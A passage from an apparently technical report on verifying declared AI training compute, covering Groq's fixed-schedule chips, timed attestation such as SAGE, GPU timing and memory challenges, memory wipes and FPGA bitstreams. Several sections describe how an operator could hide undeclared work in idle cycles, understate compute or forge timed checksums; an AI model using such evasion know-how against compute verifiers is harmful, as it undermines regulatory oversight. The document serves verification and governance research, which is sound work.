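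A verifier who counted busy cycles without knowing the matrix sizes could make a larger error than this. ResNet50, an image-recognition model that Groq used as its first test, has many layers whose weights come in blocks of 256 × 256. Such a block fills 64% of an array, so counting the array as full would overstate the useful arithmetic by 56%. A verifier who can read the program can find the matrix sizes there and correct for this.

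Repeated work is harder to identify. A schedule for training would include any recomputation of the forward pass, but the second pass uses the same instructions as the first. The verifier can therefore count hardware operations from the schedule, but to count model operations, they also need the source code or the model's design to tell which parts of the program repeat earlier work.

Groq used the same predictability to estimate the speed of programs it had not yet run. ResNet101 and ResNet152 repeat some of ResNet50's layers, and Abts and colleagues could determine how many cycles each layer took. From ResNet50's speed of 20,400 images per second, they calculated 14,300 for ResNet101 and 10,700 for ResNet152.

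### Keeping many chips in step

Large models don't fit on one TSP, so they must be split across several chips, each with its own clock. Clocks built to the same specification still run at slightly different speeds, and signals between chips take a varying time to arrive. *The Groq Software-defined Scale-out Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor* (Abts, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides for an industry conference, lists both as ways that links between chips can disrupt exact timing. The 2022 paper describes how Groq dealt with them.

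Each chip has a counter that restarts every 252 cycles. Neighbouring chips first measure how long a signal takes to travel between them. In 100,000 trials on each of seven links within one eight-chip unit, the trip took about 217 cycles on average and always between 209 and 228. One chip then acts as the reference and keeps sending its counter value to the other. Suppose it sends the value 100. By the time the message arrives, the reference counter has advanced by about 217 and, having restarted at 252, stands at 65. If the second chip's counter is at 68, it is three cycles ahead, and the hardware gradually corrects it. A chain of such pairs synchronises the whole system.

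The chips start a program together at a moment when their counters return to zero. The reference chip sends the start message at one such moment, and both chips begin at a later one, after the message has had time to arrive.

The clocks continue to drift while the program runs. Each chip has a second, unadjusted counter, and the difference between the two counters shows how far the chip's clock has drifted since the last correction. At planned points, all chips pause for a set number of cycles, lengthened or shortened by that difference. If the planned pause is 50 cycles and a chip is three cycles ahead, it pauses for 53. The chips resume almost together, but each chip's cycle count can vary slightly from run to run. An inspector comparing counts across chips would have to allow for these corrections.

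The compiler also schedules the traffic between chips. In an ordinary network, switches choose each message's route as it arrives. Suppose chips A and B both have data for chip D, and A's usual route goes through B. The link from B to D becomes congested, B signals A to slow down, and A may switch to a route through chip C. How long this takes depends on the traffic at that moment. Groq's compiler finds the conflict in advance and sends A's data through C from the start. It sets the cycle in which each vector enters each link, and the only queues are very shallow buffers where the links meet the chips. The messages need no destination address, because the receiving chip has an instruction that takes in the vector at the right time.

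This works if the compiler can determine the traffic pattern beforehand. Most of the machine-learning programs that Groq had in mind meet this condition, since they run the same sequence of matrix operations for every input.

### What the schedule leaves out

A TSP is a card in an ordinary server, called the host, which loads the program, supplies the inputs and collects the results. The host runs a normal operating system, and its transfers to and from the card vary in duration. Abts and colleagues ran BERT-Large, a language model, 24,240 times on four chips and timed each run, including these transfers. All the runs finished within 1,300 microseconds, and 99% finished in under 1,225. The compiler's prediction was usually within 2% of the measured time. Abts and colleagues attribute the differences to the transfers.

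The host would have a larger role in training. Thirty days at 900 MHz is about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ cycles, too many to store a separate instruction for each. If all 144 queues fetched new instructions at the maximum rate, they would go through enough to fill the chip's entire memory in about a tenth of a millisecond. Repeat instructions make programs much shorter, but a long training run would presumably still consist of one compiled step that the host launches repeatedly. The schedule would fix the length of that step, but not the number of steps, the idle time between them, or the data the host supplied.

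Errors are a further exception. When a stray particle or a failing part flips a single bit in memory or in a data stream, the chip corrects it without changing the timing and records the event in a register. The links between chips carry enough extra information to repair simple transmission errors on arrival, because resending a damaged message, as many networks do, would make it miss its planned cycle. If the damage is too great to repair, the hardware reports it and the software runs the whole inference again, moving the work to spare chips if the fault persists. The repeated run adds time and arithmetic that a declaration based only on the schedule would omit.

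### A runtime comparison from 2024

*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* timed several operations on Groq's chip and on Nvidia's H100 GPU. One of them, scatter_reduce, adds up the numbers that share a label. For instance, the numbers 5, 2 and 7 with the labels A, B and A give 12 for A and 2 for B. For 1,000 numbers, the operation took a fixed 10.5 microseconds on Groq's chip and an average of 30.2 microseconds on the H100, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A version that averages each group took 28.9 microseconds on Groq's chip and 74.9 on the H100.

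The Groq figures have no standard deviation because each is a single number derived from the compiled program, not an average of repeated measurements. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the H100's times vary, but it does not test whether Groq's chip takes exactly 10.5 microseconds every time. Both sets of figures exclude the time to move data to and from the chip. Two of the six researchers worked for Maxeler Technologies, a company owned by Groq.

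The BERT test did repeat its measurements, but they included the host's transfers, and Groq ran the test. The public case that the chip's timing repeats exactly therefore depends mostly on its design. That design is documented in unusual detail, and a program would give wrong answers if its timing were off, so the claim is believable. A regulator who wanted to rely on the claim should still run the same program a few thousand times on chips that Groq did not select, and count the cycles in each run.

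The 2024 researchers used Groq's chip only for inference, or running a trained model. They did all the training on GPUs and suggested that chips with fixed timing might one day handle training too.

### Whether such chips can train large models

Abts and colleagues presented the TSP in 2020 as suitable for both training and inference. The main difficulty with training is memory. A TSP has 220 MiB, all of it on the chip, while accelerators for training usually have many gigabytes of DRAM, the ordinary kind of computer memory, next to the processor. Groq described DRAM as non-deterministic in slides from 2022, and its design avoids the problem by keeping the program and all its data in on-chip memory, where every access takes a fixed time.

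Training needs much more memory per parameter than inference does. In a common method, each parameter takes up 16 bytes: 2 for the weight in 16-bit form, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that smooth the adjustments. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this comes to

$$(4.05\times10^{11}) \times 16 \approx 6.5\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes}$$

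or 6.5 terabytes. Holding it all would take about 28,000 TSPs, before counting the instructions or the intermediate results of the forward pass.

The network design in the 2022 paper allows at most 10,440 chips in 145 racks, with 2.4 terabytes of memory in total. That is enough to hold what training stores for about 150 billion parameters, at 16 bytes each, again with no space for anything else. The paper's tests with language models used no more than 16 chips.

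Arithmetic speed is less of an obstacle. At their 16-bit peak, 10,440 TSPs would perform 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ in about 60 days. A company could also keep part of the training data in the hosts' memory and send it to the chips as needed. According to the 2022 paper, multiplying by a 100,000 × 100,000 matrix requires 570 gigabytes of incoming data per second if the chip processes the blocks in one order, but only 3.7 gigabytes per second in another, which an ordinary host connection can supply. So 28,000 chips is not a strict minimum, although the compiler can fix less of a training step's duration when the step depends more on the host.

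Customers used the chips for inference. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), inference on a 70-billion-parameter model needed about 576 chips in nine racks.

### Groq 3 LPX

Nvidia took over most of Groq's technology and staff in December 2025, in a deal worth about $20 billion. Under the contract, Nvidia received a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and most of its engineers (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*, 2026), though *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) describes the deal as a purchase of Groq's assets. Two US senators complained that this arrangement let Nvidia acquire Groq without a merger review. Groq still exists as a cloud company.

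The first product of the deal is the Groq 3 LPX, a rack with 256 chips of a newer generation. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the rack was in full production, and NVIDIA (2026) names the cloud provider Nebius as its first adopter. The chip still has no caches, and the compiler still schedules it cycle by cycle. Nvidia also uses the schedule to predict how much power the chip will draw in each cycle, so that the rack's regulators can supply the current in time. Tom's Hardware reports that this reduced voltage dips by more than 60%. The 8-bit format in Nvidia's headline figures is now floating-point, so the question about integers and Article 51 does not apply to it.

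Each chip has 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, a little over twice as much as the TSP. The 6.5 terabytes needed to train a model with 405 billion parameters would fill about 13,000 of these chips, or 51 racks. The same data would fit on 23 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, although training at a reasonable speed would take thousands of them.

The new racks also have memory outside the chips. A technical description by NVIDIA lists up to 256 gigabytes of DRAM for each group of eight chips, not counting the host's own, or about 8 terabytes per rack. On paper, one rack could therefore store everything needed to train a 405-billion-parameter model. But the chips would have to fetch that data from the DRAM, and a training step that did so might no longer have an exactly predictable running time.

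Nvidia offers the LPX to speed up inference, specifically the stage in which a model produces its answer one token at a time, and recommends the Rubin GPUs for training. In one arrangement, GPUs and Groq chips share the work on every token. In each layer, the GPUs compute the attention step and pass the result to the Groq chips, which compute the next part and send their result back. A separate programmable chip connects the two sides, because the Groq chips follow a fixed schedule and the GPUs do not. The Groq chips' share of the work takes a predictable amount of time, but the time for a whole answer also depends on the GPUs.

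Racks that only run models can still add to a training total, because the EU figure includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generated such data partly on Groq 3 racks and trained on GPUs, much of the reportable computation would happen on chips with a fixed schedule. For now, scheduled chips are more likely to contribute to a compute report this way than through a complete training run.

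## What a measured running time proves about a declared job

A verifier could try to check a compute report for Groq's chip with little more than a trusted clock. The operator hands over the compiled program it claims to have run. The verifier reads from the program's schedule how many cycles it lasts and how many operations it performs. If the clock shows that the job lasted exactly that many cycles, the verifier concludes that the chip performed the declared operations.

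A running time that matches the declared job doesn't prove that the job ran, because any other program that takes the same time would give the same measurement.

### A one-second program

Take a program that lasts 900 million cycles on a chip running at 900 MHz, which is exactly one second. Its schedule keeps the matrix arrays busy in half of the cycles. In 16-bit arithmetic the arrays perform 204,800 operations per cycle, so the program performs

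$$0.5 \times (9\times10^{8}) \times 204{,}800 \approx 9.2\times10^{13}$$

operations, if every block of weights fills its array.

A program of only no-operation instructions, about 14,000 in each queue, also lasts a second but does no arithmetic. At the other extreme, a program could keep the arrays busy in every cycle. Each row of the table adds a fact to the row above.

| What the verifier knows | Operations performed in that second |
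|---|---|
| The job took one second | 0 to 7.4 × 10¹⁴ (the 8-bit peak) |
| The arithmetic was 16-bit | 0 to 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| The declared program ran, and nothing else did | 9.2 × 10¹³ |

The measured running time gives only the first row of the table. The last row, where the range narrows to a single number, requires separate evidence of which program ran.

The upper half of the range matters most for a compute report, because an operator who wants to stay below a threshold has a reason to understate its compute. If the operator declared the half-busy program but ran a fully busy one, the measured running time would be correct, but the reported compute would be half the true amount.

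Other work can also run during the idle cycles of a genuine program. In the programming language that Yang and colleagues designed for chips of this type, the programmer sets how many cycles separate one row of a matrix from the next. Widening that interval frees cycles for a second program. If the second program uses only those free cycles, the first one still finishes in its planned cycle.

If a program that should take one second takes 1.2 seconds, the declaration is false or incomplete. The operator has to explain the difference, though the cause may be innocent, such as the software repeating part of the run after a transmission error. An accurate declaration has to match the measured time, but a match does not prove that the declaration is accurate.

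### Clocks, idle time and the number of runs

The earlier steps of the argument also require the verifier to have the compiled program, not just its source code, and to know the chip's clock frequency, because the schedule fixes the number of cycles but an outside clock measures seconds. At 1 GHz, the 900 million cycles take 0.9 seconds. A verifier who believed the chip ran at 900 MHz would expect them to take a full second, and would not notice that the chip could do other work for a tenth of that second. A cycle counter on the chip would avoid the conversion, but the verifier would then have to trust a counter inside a machine that the operator controls.

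If the verifier also has good evidence that the declared program ran, it can calculate the number of operations in one run from the matrix sizes, without measuring the running time. The running time can still help establish how many times the program ran.

This is useful for training, where a host computer would probably launch the same compiled step repeatedly. A one-second step fits into 30 days at most 2,592,000 times. If the operator declares two million steps, that leaves 592,000 seconds, or almost seven days, unaccounted for. The chips may have been idle while the host loaded data or engineers repaired a fault, but they may also have been training something else, so the verifier would want records for that time.

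### What fixed timing adds

Because the cycle count on a scheduled chip doesn't depend on the data, a verifier can work out the expected time without seeing the training text or the model's weights. Replaying part of the training to check its result requires both. Checking the time still protects privacy only partially, because the compiled program reveals the layer sizes, which companies also prefer to keep secret.

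Fixed timing also lets the verifier set a narrow tolerance. Any check has to accept small deviations, which leave room for extra work. In Manjunath and Ramachandra's test, one of the ten H100 launches departed from the rest by 8%. If the verifier allows the one-second program to run 8% late, the arrays could perform another 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, or 16% of the declared arithmetic. With a tolerance of 1,000 cycles, they could perform at most about 2 × 10⁸ extra operations, or two millionths of the declared amount.

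Achieving the second figure would require a trustworthy counter on the chip. An outside clock cannot achieve it because the host's transfers to and from the card vary by far more than 1,000 cycles. Even with such a counter, a narrow tolerance limits only extra work that makes the job longer. In this example, the idle half of the schedule has room for hundreds of thousands of times as much hidden work.

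Whether a complete training step can take a fixed time depends mainly on memory. *DTX* (Shashank, 2026) describes a small training accelerator whose compiler plans the whole step in advance. The compiler can do this because the model fixes the shapes of all the matrices and the step has no branches that depend on the data. Every arithmetic unit has a fixed delay, but data transfers to and from external memory vary in duration, so the hardware makes later instructions wait until a transfer has finished.

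In one of Shashank's simulated programs, the matrix unit was busy for 9,880 of 10,543 cycles, and transfers took 2,114 cycles, mostly during the arithmetic. With slower memory, the program would take longer but do the same arithmetic. For a chip like this, the verifier can read the operation count from the program but not the exact running time.

### When the amount of work depends on the data

Mixture-of-experts models don't fit easily into a fixed schedule, because a small network called a router assigns each token to experts (separate blocks of weights) during the run. The size of each expert's input therefore depends on the data, which *Streaming Tensor Programs* (2025) treats as a central difficulty for accelerators. The paper notes that all the top-ranked open models used a mixture-of-experts design by late 2025.

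Suppose a layer has four experts of equal size, each on its own chip, and the router sends each of 1,000 tokens to one of them. The experts receive 400, 300, 200 and 100 tokens. In the next batch, each may receive 250. Both batches take 1,000 passes through an expert, so the operation count is predictable, but the running time isn't, because it depends on how the router splits the tokens. The first batch takes 1.6 times as long as the second because the other chips have to wait for the one with 400 tokens.

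Engineers can make the time predictable again by giving every expert a fixed capacity. *X-MoE* (2025) describes the usual method, which fills unused places with zeros and drops the tokens that don't fit. With a capacity of 250, the first batch would drop 200 tokens, 150 at the first expert and 50 at the second. With a capacity of 400 it would drop none, but the chips would perform 1,600 passes, 600 of them on zeros. A verifier who counted operations from that schedule would overstate the layer's useful arithmetic by 60%.

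The excess can be larger in real models. In an example in *MegaBlocks* (2022), avoiding dropped tokens more than doubled the arithmetic in the expert layers. The paper also cites models that needed capacities up to 11 times an even share of the tokens, and the capacity needed jumped unpredictably during training. Some hardware requires fixed capacities. The neural processors in Apple's computers, for example, cannot handle inputs whose size changes at run time, so *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) assigns larger capacities to the more popular experts and allows some tokens to be dropped.

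Newer training software avoids the wasted work. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reserves a fixed amount of memory for each expert but computes only on the tokens that arrive. A verifier who inferred the amount of computation from the fixed sizes in the program would overestimate it. *MeshRT* (2026) takes an intermediate approach for running models on a wafer-sized chip. The compiler fixes the possible paths between the router and the experts, and a short header on each token's data selects among them at run time.

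NVIDIA assigns expert layers to its Groq 3 chips during inference. If their running time is the same for every batch, the schedule presumably has to allow for the largest load. The operator should then declare the capacity and how many slots held real tokens, and the verifier would have to check the second number by some means other than timing.

### Using a clock to identify a program

A verifier can use timing to help establish which program is on a machine by choosing a task that is hard to fake quickly. This is called timing-based attestation. Attestation is evidence from a device about the program loaded or running on it. It is usually a message signed with a secret key inside the hardware, but timing-based attestation doesn't need such a key.

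The verifier sends the machine an unpredictable number. A small program on the machine uses it to read its own code in a random order, millions of times, and combines what it reads into a checksum. If someone has changed the code, the checksum comes out wrong. An attacker can try to avoid this by redirecting the reads to a copy of the original code stored elsewhere, but that takes at least one extra instruction for each read. Over millions of reads, the extra instructions cause a delay that the verifier can measure, so the verifier accepts the checksum only if it is correct and arrives on time.

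Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues, in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, tested this on 31 identical office PCs. Their system detected changed code across ten network links, although forging the checksum slowed the machine by only 1.7% on average. They aimed to keep each check to around a tenth of a second so users wouldn't notice it. At that length, a 1.7% slowdown adds less than two milliseconds. They also built a version that measured time with a counter in the PC's security chip, which avoids variable network delays.

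### SAGE, a timed checksum on a GPU

On a GPU, the method has to cope with the varying delays that normally make timing unreliable. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2023) does this for Nvidia's A100. Its verifier is a program on the same machine, inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that the machine's other software cannot read or change.

The researchers designed the checksum program to leave no spare capacity on the GPU. It runs on all 108 of the chip's multiprocessors and uses all their registers, which are the fastest storage on the chip. A read from main memory takes 250 to 500 cycles, and the program does other arithmetic while it waits. It also has to be about as fast as such a program can be, because an attacker with a faster version could use the time saved to forge the answer. Nvidia doesn't document the chip's lowest-level instructions, so the researchers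 worked out their format and wrote the critical part by hand.

In the main test, the program repeated a loop of 428 instructions 100,000 times. It reached 99% of the GPU's peak instruction rate and took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 over 100 runs. The researchers set the limit at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds. They expected about 0.5% of honest runs to exceed it, in which case the verifier would repeat the check. Then they added one do-nothing instruction to the loop. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the minimum they reported was 0.4966, just over the limit.

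This result is impressive for a chip with dynamic scheduling, but the margin was only 0.2 milliseconds, and it was measured on a simplified version of the program. The full design rewrites part of its own code as it runs to resist some attacks. It reached only 75% of peak because the GPU had to wait for new instructions, and Ivanov and colleagues did not repeat the added-instruction test on it.

After a successful check, the GPU and the enclave agree on a secret key. The GPU then accepts only commands that carry proof of this key, and the checked software launches the user's program. For tasks that originally took more than 14.24 milliseconds, this added less than 5% to the running time. Recomputing the expected checksum for the half-second test took the verifier 21.6 seconds on an AMD processor and 102 seconds on an Intel one.

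SAGE can therefore show which program ran, and a verifier who can read that program can work out the operation count. But its assumptions suit a customer who fears hackers. Ivanov and colleagues trust the hardware, its firmware and the enclave, and they assume that the verifier knows the exact GPU model, the number of cores and the clock speed. They also assume that the attacker controls the software remotely. In a compute report, however, the party under suspicion owns the machine and can open it. Inspections and seals might compensate for that access well enough to satisfy a regulator, but probably not a rival state.

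### Four timed challenges for GPUs

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case, in which the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host. The verifier sends tasks with fresh random inputs to the GPU, then checks the answers and how long they take. Other work on the same chip competes for its resources and delays the answers. The method does not try to identify the operator's program.

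The first task is a hash puzzle. The GPU tries one input after another until a scrambling function produces a number below a given target, which takes a random number of attempts. On an Nvidia T4, the solving times followed an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the verifier needs about 100 puzzles to estimate the average to within about 10%. Solving took longer when a small language model was running on the same GPU, and longer still with a larger one that filled about 9 GB of memory.

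The second task is a chain of squarings in which each step needs the result of the one before. For example, a chain that starts from 3 and keeps only the remainder after division by 77 runs 3, 9, 4, 16, 25. The real task uses far larger numbers and up to about a million steps. More processors don't shorten a chain, so its length sets a minimum running time. The researchers ran 256 chains at once on the T4, and the times varied much less than those of the hash puzzles. The task uses the GPU's general-purpose units, so it is sensitive to other work on those units.

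The third task uses the separate matrix units that run most AI arithmetic. An H100 multiplies matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, again as a puzzle with a random number of attempts. By the 2mkn rule, one such product takes 7.0 × 10¹³ operations, or at least 71 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. To check that C is the product of A and B without repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a random list of numbers x, multiplies B by x and then A by the result, and compares this with C times x. With the small matrices from the first section and x = (1, 1), both calculations give (122, 293). For the large matrices, the check takes about a ten-thousandth of the arithmetic of the full multiplication. One check can miss an error, so Monfared and colleagues use five.

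The fourth task tests memory. The verifier has the H100 store a 60 GB block of random data, which takes up most of its memory. At unpredictable moments within each two-minute period, the verifier sends a query that the GPU can answer only by reading from all over the block. Answers came more than 350 milliseconds later when the block was in the host's memory than when it was in the GPU's, and the two cases were easy to distinguish in 550 measurements. When a model with 72 billion parameters ran on the same GPU, part of the block no longer fit and the answers were noticeably late.

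The first three tasks run continuously. Over ten minutes, they raised the GPU's power use and slowed the language models sharing it. The memory test barely affected power use or speed, but a declared job could use only the GPU memory that the test left free, which rules out the test during most large training runs.

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators, not proof that a computation took place correctly. They set no thresholds for particular hardware and didn't measure how often the tests would raise a false alarm or miss a violation. Delays are also hard to interpret because a declared job delays the answers just as an undeclared one does. A verifier would need to know how much delay the declared job should cause, which is hard to predict on a GPU.

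### Proving that memory is empty

Undeclared training requires storing weights between sessions. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports experiments by the engineering company Amodo in which the verifier has a machine overwrite all its memory with numbers derived from a secret starting value. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations, with a deadline too short to recompute them. In the tests, the processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond allowed, but reconstructing a missing number took at least 65,536. A correct answer on time therefore shows that the machine had stored the number. Because these numbers fill the memory, they leave no space for anything else.

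samdorey estimates from tests on an H200 server that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them. The wipe cannot run during a training job, but it could be useful between declared jobs to make sure that nothing carries over.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* groups SAGE and the memory wipes together as timed tests of what a machine has in its memory. Most of these tests need a timing device close to the chip. A server reads its own memory in about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds and another server's in 1 to 2 microseconds, and network noise would hide that difference from a distant clock. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe in the network can distinguish local reads from remote ones.

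The table sets these tests against the four questions about a declared job.

| Test | Question it helps answer | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Running time on a fixed schedule | How long the job ran | The time matches the declared program, as it would for any program of that length |
| SAGE | Which program ran | The GPU launched the expected code, if the hardware and enclave are sound |
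| Hash puzzle | Whether other work ran | Over many puzzles, the GPU had the expected capacity free |
| Chain of squarings | Whether other work ran | The general-purpose units were free, and at least a minimum time passed |
| Matrix puzzle | Whether other work ran | The matrix units performed the verifier's arithmetic at the expected speed |
| Memory block | Whether other work ran | No large model displaced the block when the question came |
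| Memory wipe | Whether other work ran | Almost nothing survived from before the wipe |

None of these methods measures the operations in the declared job. The matrix puzzle comes closest, but it counts operations in a task the verifier set. To measure the job itself, the verifier still has to identify the program through attestation, replay or a secure processor beside the chip, as in the FlexHEG proposal.

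### Timed tests on a chip with a fixed schedule

All these tests ran on GPUs or ordinary computers. How they would work on Groq's chip is a matter of inference from its design.

The clearest advantage is in handling the delay that a declared job causes. On Groq's chip, the compiler could schedule the verifier's task and the declared program together, so that the answer is due in a known cycle while the job is running. The task could also occupy idle cycles in which other work might hide. In the one-second program, the idle half has room for 9.2 × 10¹³ operations, more than one of Monfared and colleagues' large matrix products requires. The matrices would have to be smaller, because each one that size takes up about 2 GB and the chip has 220 MiB of memory. The verifier's task could probably fill only some of the idle cycles, because many are needed for things such as waiting for data to cross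 the chip.

A fixed schedule would also support what Cankaya calls resource accounting, which compares how busy the hardware should have been with how much output it produced. Working out how busy a GPU should have been requires simulating the hardware, whereas the compiled program for a chip with a fixed schedule already lists which units are busy in each cycle. The verifier still has to know that this program is the one that ran.

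A timed checksum like SAGE's is a harder case. The chip itself would add no random variation, so a delay of a few cycles could reveal tampering if the verifier had a trustworthy counter. But tampering causes a delay only if the checksum program has no idle slots and no faster version exists, and both are hard to establish for a chip with 144 instruction queues. When Yang and colleagues let their compiler search freely for a schedule for a matrix multiplication in 32 blocks, it found none within the time allowed. With some of the timings set by hand, it found a working schedule for 1,636 blocks, but not necessarily the fastest one. An operator with more engineers and time might find a faster schedule.

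## FPGAs, where the circuit itself is the schedule

On Groq's chip, the schedule is a list of instructions for fixed hardware units. On a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), the user also designs the units, by deciding after buying the chip how to connect its small general-purpose parts. The resulting circuit determines what happens in each clock cycle.

Most of an FPGA's parts are lookup tables. A table with six inputs stores 64 bits, one for each combination of inputs, so it can reproduce any logical function of six signals. Wires with programmable switches connect the tables, and the chip also has ready-made multiplier blocks and small memories. *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses AMD's Alveo U50, which has 872,000 lookup tables, 5,952 multiplier blocks and 28.4 megabytes of on-chip memory.

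A file called the bitstream sets the contents of every table and the position of every switch. Loading a different bitstream turns the same chip into a different circuit.

### From source code to clock cycles

Engineers can specify a circuit in detail by hand, or they can write a program in a language such as C++ and let a compiler design the circuit, which is called high-level synthesis. The compiler determines how many adders and multipliers to build and which operation each one performs in each cycle. Other software then places every part on the chip, routes the wires and writes the bitstream.

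The compiler usually turns a loop into a pipeline, which works like an assembly line. Each iteration passes through a series of stages, and the next one enters before the first has finished. The depth is the number of cycles one iteration needs to pass through, and the interval is the number of cycles between one start and the next. The whole loop takes

$$\text{cycles} = \text{depth} + \text{interval} \times (\text{iterations} - 1)$$

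With a depth of 40, an interval of 1 and a million iterations, this gives 1,000,039 cycles, or about 3.3 milliseconds at 300 MHz. An interval of 2 would almost double the time, to 6.7 milliseconds.

The formula doesn't contain the number of arithmetic units. A loop that does one multiplication per iteration takes as long as one that does a thousand in parallel, if both have the same depth and interval. A verifier therefore has to get the operations per iteration from the design.

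The interval often depends on how the circuit handles conflicts. *Wavefront Threading Enables Effective High-Level Synthesis* (Pelton, Sapek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop that adds each number to a running total for its label. Each iteration takes four cycles to read the label, the number and the current total, and then write the new total. If two numbers in a row have the same label, the second iteration must not read the total before the first has updated it.

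One solution is to start a new iteration only every second cycle. Three numbers then take 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 cycles, whatever their labels. Alternatively, the circuit can start an iteration every cycle and wait only when labels clash. Three numbers with different labels then take 6 cycles, while three numbers labelled 5, 7 and 7 take 7 cycles. This version is faster, but its running time depends on the data. Pelton and colleagues note that commercial tools typically use the fixed interval, which is also better for a verifier.

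### Where fixed timing ends

A pipeline keeps to its schedule only if its data arrive on time. On-chip memory returns data after a known number of cycles, but the delay for external memory varies because it has to pause regularly to refresh its contents and several parts of the design may compete for it. Transfers from the host computer also vary in timing.

Designers often handle this with handshakes. The sending part signals that it has data, the receiving part signals that it is ready, and the value moves only when both signals are on. As with dynamic scheduling on a GPU, the result is correct but the running time is unpredictable.

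Satnam Singh compared FPGAs with Groq's chip in a 2022 talk, *The Virtuous Cycles of Determinism*. Both are spatial chips, which lay operations out over many units and pass data between them. Singh says both have a deterministic model of computing and memories spread across the chip, but differ in the size of their units and in how those units communicate. The claim that the exact cycle count is known at compile time is only about Groq's chip. That limit seems right, because an FPGA allows a fixed schedule but also lets a designer build caches, arbiters and other circuits that make timing vary.

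Singh also hoped to use Groq's predictability to switch quickly between several workloads on one chip. This would benefit customers, but a verifier looking for undeclared work would have more to check.

Intel's compiler for neural networks on FPGAs reports several estimates of a network's speed, based on different assumptions (*FPGA AI Suite Handbook*, 2025). The most optimistic estimate assumes that all the weights fit on the chip and that no data move to or from external memory, while the final estimate includes the overhead of those transfers.

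All the estimates also assume a clock frequency. A circuit can run only as fast as its slowest connection allows, and engineers don't know that speed for certain until the software has placed and wired every part. Intel recommends using at most about 70% of the general logic, so that the design fits and reaches its intended frequency. At 250 MHz, the million-iteration pipeline would take 4.0 milliseconds instead of 3.3.

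Engineers can get fixed timing on these chips when they need it. In the planned upgrade of the ATLAS detector at CERN, the first stage of electronics will receive data 40 million times a second and must decide within 10 microseconds what to keep. *AMD Versal AI-Engines for fixed latency environments* (Xiotidis, Clarke Hall and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AMD's AI Engines, small processors beside the programmable logic, could do part of this work. In the paper's version of an image-network layer, the compiler fixes the loop lengths and padding in advance, so the sequence of arithmetic instructions doesn't depend on the input. The weights stay in the memory next to each processor, which holds only 32 kilobytes. Training a large language model under these conditions would be much harder.

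### Microsoft's Brainwave

Microsoft used FPGAs for AI on a large scale in Project Brainwave. The system ran trained models for Bing's search features and the Azure cloud, according to *Serving DNNs in Real Time at Datacenter Scale with Project Brainwave* (2018). *A Configurable Cloud-Scale DNN Processor for Real-Time AI* (Fowers, Ovtcharov and colleagues, 2018) describes the system's central component, a neural network processor that Microsoft's engineers built out of an FPGA's logic. On Intel's Stratix 10 chip, the processor had 96,000 multiply-accumulate units running at 250 MHz, for a peak of 48 trillion operations per second.

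Brainwave's schedule was only partly fixed. A small conventional processor, also built from the FPGA's logic, issued instructions while the program ran. Layers of schedulers then expanded each instruction into simpler operations, in the largest case more than seven million from a single instruction. The program could also branch depending on its input, which some models need because sentences and recordings differ in length. Brainwave usually kept the weights in on-chip memory, which avoided the variable delays of external memory.

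The benchmark included GRUs, an older type of network for speech and text that processes a sequence one step at a time. Each step multiplies the data by six square matrices of weights. For a network of width h, the 2mkn rule gives about 12h² operations per step. The time per step below is the total measured time divided by the number of steps.

| Width of the network | Operations per step | Time per step | Utilisation |
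|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 12.6 million | 2.53 µs | 10.4% |
| 1,536 | 28.3 million | 2.54 µs | 23.3% |
| 2,048 | 50.3 million | 2.54 µs | 41.2% |
| 2,560 | 78.6 million | 2.65 µs | 61.8% |
| 2,816 | 95.2 million | 2.65 µs | 74.8% |

The widest network did 7.6 times as much arithmetic per step as the narrowest, but each step took only 5% longer. Fowers and colleagues explain that the processor's long pipeline and large arithmetic units take about the same time for a small network as for a large one. These are measurements of the ambiguity described in the previous section.

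The high peak rate depends on a coarse number format. In this test, each number had its own sign bit and two other bits, and shared a five-bit exponent with a group of other numbers. Under the EU rule, each multiplication would still count in full.

Later FPGA systems for language models also focus on inference. One system listed in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* runs the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on four AMD cards at about 120 tokens per second.

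### What a bitstream can prove

For a circuit built to do one job, the bitstream is a complete record of the hardware that did it. Any other circuit on the chip must also be in the bitstream, so a verifier who could read the file would find undeclared circuits as well as the declared one. With Brainwave, the bitstream would identify only the processor, and the verifier would need separate evidence of which model it ran.

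It is difficult to get an operation count from the bitstream, which contains table entries and switch settings. The verifier would have to reconstruct the arithmetic from these, and manufacturers generally don't publish the full format. Counting the multiplier blocks is not enough. Brainwave used 5,245 of them on the Stratix 10 for its 96,000 multiply-accumulate units, because the engineers packed several small multiplications into one block and built other multipliers from ordinary logic. Even a full circuit diagram may omit the number of iterations, which the host can supply while the circuit runs.

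Asking the operator for the source code would probably be easier. The verifier could compile it with the same software and settings, check that the result matches the declared bitstream, and count the operations in the source. But this reveals the whole design, which the operator may want to keep secret.

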